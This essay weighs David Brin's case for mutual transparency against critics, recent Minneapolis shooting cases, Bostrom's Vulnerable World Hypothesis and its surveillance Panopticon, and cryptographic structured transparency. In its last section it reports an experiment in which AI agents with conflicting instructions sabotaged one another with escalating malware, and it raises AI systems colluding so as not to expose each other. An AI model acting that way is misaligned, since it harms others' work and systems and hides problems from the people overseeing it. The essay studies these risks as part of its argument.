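What followed was much slower. Minnesota's authorities wanted to investigate for themselves and sued in March for access to the federal evidence. In July federal officials handed over hard drives they had been withholding (Wermus, *Metro Surge shootings*, 2026). By October they had stopped sharing evidence again. The state was still trying to get the officers' phones and recordings of important interviews, and Pretti's parents said that in nine months nobody in the federal government had contacted them with any substantive information (Associated Press, *Alex Pretti's parents say federal government is shielding agents involved in his killing*, 2026).

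Ten days earlier, an immigration agent in the same city had shot Julio Cesar Sosa-Celis, a Venezuelan immigrant, in the leg, and officials said that he and his roommate had attacked the agent with a snow shovel. Officials held the video and could view it within hours, but they took weeks to back away from the story and drop the charges against the two men, and the public first saw the footage in April, according to Axios' *New video contradicts ICE's original story about North Minneapolis shooting* (2026). Public video of Pretti's death undermined the official account on the day it appeared, a large difference that Brin would predict.

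Brin would have more trouble explaining the penalties. Christian Castro, the agent in the Sosa-Celis case, faces a criminal charge even though the public saw that footage so late. Rose and Mannix (2026) found in *Trump's DOJ Blocked Serious ICE Shooting Charge* that a federal prosecutor had planned to charge him with violating Sosa-Celis's civil rights, but the Justice Department's leaders allowed only a charge of making false statements. Castro pleaded not guilty on 4 September (Hunter, 2026, *ICE agent pleads not guilty to making false statements about Minneapolis shooting*). In both cases the federal government kept control of evidence or charges involving its own agents, and more filming by the public could not change that.

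The phones didn't prevent Pretti's death either. He was filming the officers shortly before they shot him, and other people around him were filming too. Phones may still deter some officers, since a shooting that an officer decides against leaves no video. But the case is evidence against any strong version of the idea that officers behave well because strangers are watching, as the officer arresting the shoplifter does in City Two.

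### The same pictures, read differently

Equal access to pictures doesn't give people an equal ability to search or interpret them. A police department can pay staff and buy software to go through thousands of hours of footage, while a resident of City Two has only a wristwatch to view it on and whatever time is free. Brin's associations would do much to narrow this gap, as would newspapers. In the Pretti case, journalists compared films from several angles almost frame by frame and published what they found. But that was a killing in the middle of a national crisis, and someone complaining about a rough arrest that drew no national attention can't expect six newsrooms to help.

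Even careful viewers may disagree about what a video shows. On 7 January, also in Minneapolis, an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car. Trump administration officials who watched a bystander's video saw an agent firing in self-defence, while some Democrats saw a reckless use of power. Experts told FactCheck.org that such disagreements are common and that the early evidence couldn't settle the matter (*Politicians Reach Different Conclusions on Minnesota Shooting Video*, 2026). Eleven months later the department still maintained that Good had "weaponized her vehicle", and her family's lawsuit still alleged that she was driving away from the agent (Newsweek, *Race against clock to serve ice agent in Renée good killing*, 2026). Brin can reply that a disputed video is better than no video, since without one the agency's version might have stood almost unopposed. That is true,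 but a court or an election still has to decide the dispute.

### Wrongs that everyone can see

Brin's theory works best on corruption that depends on secrecy. In *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, Peter McCluskey objects that much of the corruption he knows of isn't secret. Politicians take campaign contributions and reward the donors with, say, quotas on imported sugar. Both the contributions and the quotas can be public, and the arrangement survives because only the people who gain from it have enough at stake to change their votes.

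If a hypothetical quota costs each of a hundred million households $10 a year and the money goes to a thousand growers, each grower gains a million dollars a year. No household will choose a senator because of $10, but a grower will gladly spend $100,000 to keep the quota.

Brin's best answer is again to unite the people who lose out or find a rival elite. A confectioner who buys sugar by the ton has as good a reason to fight the quota as the growers have to defend it, and a consumers' association could collect a dollar from each member. This will sometimes work, but it requires organising people who already have the facts, which another camera would not help to do.

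### Neighbours as the powerful

McCluskey's more serious objection is that Brin, like most novelists, looks for villains in small groups plotting against the public. Large parts of the population openly supported slavery, apartheid and witch burning. A majority that intends to persecute a minority doesn't need to hide, and better information about who belongs to the minority only helps it. In City Two, residents could see who goes into a gay bar or an unpopular place of worship and refuse those people a job or a flat without breaking any rule about cameras.

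Brin replies in the book that modern societies have become far more tolerant of eccentricity, and that gay people won acceptance by coming out and could never have won it by hiding. McCluskey thinks Brin has the order partly wrong. He argues that tolerance of sexual differences was already growing, which made it safer for people to try being open, and that their openness then pushed the half-tolerant to choose a side. He asks in how many parts of the United States a cloned child could safely admit to being a clone.

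Brin also argues that the best weapon against intolerant people is to expose their own "peccadiloes". McCluskey answers that this works only if everyone has about the same amount to hide. In a town where a teacher would lose her job for being gay, discovering that the head of the school board drinks won't help her much.

In his 2013 essay, Brin adds that people with the power to see would insist on enforceable privacy beyond the bedroom and the toilet. They might, but a majority is most likely to protect the kinds of privacy it wants for itself. McCluskey would rather rely on encryption, which lets people keep their messages and finances private without their neighbours' approval. But he suspects that people won't be able to treat what they do in public as private, and encryption can't hide their physical movements.

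## Surveillance as a defence against catastrophe

Brin and his critics argue mostly about wrongs that a society can survive, such as a mugging or a rough arrest. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considers catastrophes that could end a civilization. He compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided black balls by luck.

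### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example changes one fact of physics. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept this secret for long, because other people would have worked it out. No government could confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

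Bostrom generalizes from this case to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, no institution reliably solves the gravest disputes between states, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

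A few people would destroy civilization even if doing so brought great harm to themselves. Bostrom calls them the *apocalyptic residual* and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The threat of punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to accept it, even if capture is certain.

Winning over half of these people wouldn't help much either. Devastation might take hundreds of attackers if each could destroy one city, or a single attacker with a bad enough virus, and nobody knows in advance which kind of weapon will become available. Suppose the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere in a range of three to six orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely. Halving the number of would-be attackers lowers it by only log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of an order of magnitude, so the risk falls by 5 to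 10 percent, which matches Bostrom's rough estimate.

He concludes that only *preventive policing* could deal with such weapons in general. It means watching people closely enough to stop a destructive act before they carry it out.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" (the Orwellian name is deliberate), in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag is covered in cameras and microphones and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Both AI systems and people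 monitor the officers for abuse.

Bostrom calculates that watching everyone on Earth would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that is $1.12 trillion a year. He thinks falling technology costs may soon allow that price, but he doesn't estimate what the system would cost today. He adds that at $140 per person it would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. Street cameras have achieved nothing like that, but they don't follow people indoors or have software analysing every feed.

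Bostrom treats the hypothesis as one reason for stronger surveillance, weighted roughly by the chance that it is true. He doesn't recommend building the Panopticon, and offers "no judgment" on whether this reason outweighs those against. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers. But he warns that a full system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond.

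### Which city is it?

Bostrom doesn't cite Brin, but his Panopticon is recognisably City One with internal checks on the monitoring officers. The public never sees the feeds or the monitoring stations, and has to trust the people who oversee the officers.

Bostrom's system also goes further than either of Brin's cities. City Two keeps cameras out of homes, but someone with glass, metal and a battery could build Bostrom's hypothetical bomb at a kitchen table, and City Two would miss it no matter who was watching. Catching the bomb-maker would require cameras in homes, which would end the privacy there that Brin insists on. The system would also have to cover the whole world. Redmond could turn down its plate readers, but Bostrom says that if a single attack could kill billions, even one state's refusal to monitor its citizens would be unacceptable. He therefore pairs preventive policing with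 a global authority strong enough to compel every state.

One of his endnotes describes a system closer to City Two. An anonymized clip could go to 100 randomly chosen citizens instead of straight to an officer. The citizens would have a duty to watch it and vote, and the authorities would receive the original if at least 10 percent thought it needed investigation.

Suppose each viewer independently misjudges a harmless clip 5 percent of the time. On average, five of the 100 viewers vote to forward it, and the binomial distribution gives a chance of about 2.8 percent that ten or more do. If the software flagged one harmless clip per person per year, everyone would have to watch 100 clips a year and the authorities would receive about 225 million innocent ones, or about 28,000 for each member of an apocalyptic residual of 8,000. The result also depends heavily on how suspicious a clip looks.

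| Viewers likely to find the clip suspicious | Chance that it reaches the authorities |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 10 percent | 55 percent |
| 20 percent | 99.8 percent |

Someone whose harmless hobby or form of worship looks sinister to a fifth of the public would be reported almost every time the software flagged it. By the same arithmetic, if only one viewer in twenty could recognise a dangerous step in a laboratory, the panel would fail to forward 97 percent of the clips that showed it. The panel also judges only fellow citizens, so it gives the public no view of the freedom officers.

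### The case for watching each other

*The Transparent Society: A radical transformation that we should probably undergo*, a 2019 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues for letting everyone watch everyone, and claims that most attacks of the easy-nukes kind would then fail without any special law. Suppose someone found a way to make a species-ending virus with common laboratory equipment. Biotechnology workers could notice which colleague had read about the method, kept a copy, seemed unusually moody or gone to the laboratory at 3 a.m. People could then survive the danger even if every government failed to recognise it. Colleagues have an advantage over the Panopticon's distant officers, who may not know what normal work looks like.

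One commenter expected any such scheme to stop "exactly halfway", with ordinary lives open to all while people at the top kept their privacy for reasons of national security or because they lived on private islands without cameras. The author replied that a scheme that stopped halfway should be undone completely. But the people who would have to undo it gain from leaving it in place. When Washington State closed its plate-reader images to the public, Everett and Stanwood switched their cameras back on. Another commenter repeated Brin's argument from inevitability, answering that one-way watching is already spreading by default and so can't count as a special risk of opening the cameras.

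The author also made two large concessions. The author might drop the idea entirely if wargames showed that a country couldn't do without secret services. The protection against easy nukes would also be only "fairly reliable", which the author admitted is not reliable enough.

### Could City Two stop an attack?

Accountability restrains people who worry about what will happen to them afterwards, like the officer arresting the shoplifter. Someone who wants to end civilization doesn't worry about that, so City Two would have to catch that person during the preparations. A resident would have to be watching the right feed, understand what they were seeing and get help there in time. A LessWrong commenter asked how much it helps to watch the police when they still have all the guns. The commenter was worried about oppression, but the police having all the guns also matters here, because residents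 who spotted an attacker would need the police to act.

Public attention is also scarce. Another commenter observed that people look at what is most interesting, even if it isn't the most important, and that one unnoticed attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If City Two had a 99 percent chance of catching each attacker and a hundred people tried, it would have only a 37 percent chance of stopping them all. The Panopticon would need the same near-perfect record, but its software would at least check every feed.

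Open feeds would create an *information hazard* too, Bostrom's term for a risk that comes from spreading true information. A public camera in a laboratory would show the dangerous method to everyone, including the few people who want to use it. Even a hint can be enough. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Ted Taylor, an American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee about a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. After reading the interview, a physicist named Peter Zimmerman carried out the design. (Anyone who wanted to build it would still have needed plutonium.)

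Defenders of openness can reply that publicising a danger lets more people work on defences, and that secrecy protects officials from criticism. The journalist Howard Morland made the second argument when *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s. These are good arguments when a defence exists and people can build it quickly, but there may be no defence against easy nukes.

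In City Two, any citizen can look into the camera control room, so a bomb-maker could check whether the police were watching his street. The city could delay the control-room feed by a few hours, but then nobody outside would be watching the police during those hours.

### Tyranny without end

Openness has more to offer against permanent tyranny, a catastrophe that the Panopticon itself could cause. Bostrom grants that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. He writes that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". A system able to intercept every bomb-maker could also intercept every conspirator, so a tyranny that controlled it might never fall. Bostrom counts the permanent ruin of humanity's future as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction.

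Keeping the system on standby until an emergency would reduce everyday intrusion, but Bostrom calls the result "turnkey totalitarianism", because it would be ready for anyone who took control of it. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might still lower the overall danger by preventing a cruder one begun in a panic. That depends on the project staying under the control of careful people. In City Two, residents could see officials start to misuse the system while there was still time to vote them out or refuse to cooperate. The killings in Minneapolis show that seeing an abuse doesn't ensure that anyone is held accountable, but people living under a secret system might not learn of the abuse at all.

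Brin addressed this choice in a seminar, which the Foresight Institute summarises in *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*. He discussed what he calls "small kills all", the idea that technology will let small groups do massive damage. He says that Chinese intellectuals use this idea to justify a society controlled from the top. He answers that such societies are stable but "stupid", and that 90 percent of our systems for detecting errors are "flat and reciprocal", meaning that people check each other. The summary gives no source for the figure. Mutual criticism tends to correct mistakes after somebody has made them, which would be too late if the mistake let someone use a weapon that kills billions. Brin's point applies better to the watchers, since a central office that misread the warning signs would have nobody to correct it.

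Brin also admits that a 51 percent majority could use openness to suppress the other 49 percent. His remedy is a culture in which people dislike nosiness more than anything else and treat anyone who complains about a neighbour's nonconformity as a bully. This would make City Two much more pleasant to live in but worse at stopping attacks, because the LessWrong plan depends on colleagues who notice each other's moods and ask about visits at 3 a.m.

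### Answers without pictures

In both of Brin's cities, whoever checks for danger has to see the pictures. Bostrom mentions an alternative, *structured transparency*, which means designing an information system so that each party learns only what a stated purpose requires. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, give the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. A surveillance video reveals far more than its purpose requires. To show that a suspect was on a certain corner, the police must also show who else was there, and anyone who receives a copy can use it for other purposes.

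A trusted institution could keep the video and answer only permitted questions, but it would see everything, so somebody would have to watch it, and somebody else would have to watch them. Trask and colleagues call this the *recursive oversight problem*. Brin would address it by giving everyone access to the cameras, whereas Trask and colleagues would use cryptography. In *secure multi-party computation*, several parties work out an answer together from data that none of them can read. An auditor could use such tools to test whether the police had run only permitted searches, without learning whom they had searched for. An additional overseer would then not have to see everyone's secrets.

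The parties can also share control, so the system runs only when enough of them agree. Suppose five bodies hold keys, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt and a 95 percent chance of answering an urgent call. If the system needs all five keys, the chance that corrupt keyholders can run it alone is 1 in 100,000, but a real alarm has a 23 percent chance of going unanswered. If any three keys are enough, the chance of an unanswered alarm falls to about 0.1 percent, while the chance of abuse rises to nearly 1 percent. If one government appoints all five bodies, their failures aren't independent and most of the protection disappears.

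A detector can be trained only on weapons that somebody has imagined, just as a dog can find explosives only because somebody knew which smells to train it on. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon-dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium dust, where fire is practically unknown. Someone who learned enough chemistry could start a blaze that fed on the sand and the air and consumed everything in its path, though Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. Inspectors there would have no reason to look for sparks. A surveillance system limited to preset questions would miss such a danger, while a person watching the whole video might at least notice something odd.

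Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that their tools are morally neutral, and that someone could use them to manipulate people while keeping the data perfectly private. The public would still need to see the rules and be able to change them.

Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, calls his goal *provably beneficial surveillance*. He asks whether a system could suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible. He cites both Brin's book and Schneier's attack on it without choosing between them, and he doesn't offer a design.

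Nielsen is hopeful partly because Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency have done much less harm than he would have expected from how much they know. That is weak evidence about how an agency would behave if it had orders to intercept people before they act. His other reason, that obvious improvements remain untried, is more persuasive. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or effective competition, and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives. Brin would want the same improvements. But Nielsen also thinks that surveillance tends naturally towards monopoly, which would make competition hard to sustain.

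### Doubts about the premises

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a blind draw from the urn. Engineers build new technologies on existing ones in steps they can explain, so Ćirković wants researchers to map the possible technologies, identify the black balls and avoid developing them. This would address the problem earlier than surveillance does. But the map would be an information hazard, because attackers could use it to find dangerous technologies, and somebody would still have to stop them from developing those technologies.

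He also argues that the apocalyptic residual isn't a fixed group. Totalitarian rule can turn people against humanity, as it does Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Surveillance that drifted towards totalitarianism could therefore create more of the people it was meant to catch. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel can't show how common it is. On Bostrom's assumptions, doubling or halving the residual would change the risk only slightly, so the effect would have to be very large to be decisive.

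Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised Brin's side of the argument in April 2025. According to BlockTempo, a Chinese-language news site, he wrote that openness had sacrificed ordinary people's privacy without effectively checking power. He also pointed out that some institutions need secrecy to work. Without secret ballots, for example, people could bribe or threaten voters. Bostrom's panels of 100 citizens would need secret ballots too, because an attacker's friends could otherwise find out who had voted to forward the clip.

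### Brin on AI

Software could ease City Two's shortage of attention, but somebody would then have to check the software. Brin's recent work applies reciprocal accountability to AI systems. Brin (2026) wrote in January that competition among people such as lawyers, businesses and scientists is the only method that has ever tamed human predators, and that AI systems could likewise "hold each other accountable". In March he published a book on the subject, *AIlien Minds* (2026). Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), an interview about the book, covers his proposals that every AI agent should need a unique digital licence and that "white hat" AI should fight harmful systems on people's behalf.

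That August, Brin (2026), in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, discussed an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Researchers gave three AI agents access to the same software project, with incompatible instructions and no warning about each other. Each agent assumed the others were impeding it on purpose, and they began sabotaging one another with increasingly aggressive malware. The researchers noted that agents lack the norms, reputations and means of recourse that help people coordinate. Brin would add "incentives" and "accountability" to that list, and he calls competition under well-defined incentives the only conceivable route to a soft landing.

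The experiment shows that agents can fight when nobody has given them rules for dealing with each other. It didn't test whether Brin's incentives or licences would have prevented the fight. Brin also acknowledges that agents can collaborate against a shared target. Systems that collaborate may not expose each other, just as human elites sometimes don't. A licence would help identify the agent responsible for an attack, but identification would come too late for the worst attacks. The white-hat systems would have to intercept those attacks, and whoever ran the systems would have much the same power as Bostrom's freedom officers, unless several rivals ran them and could inspect each other's work.
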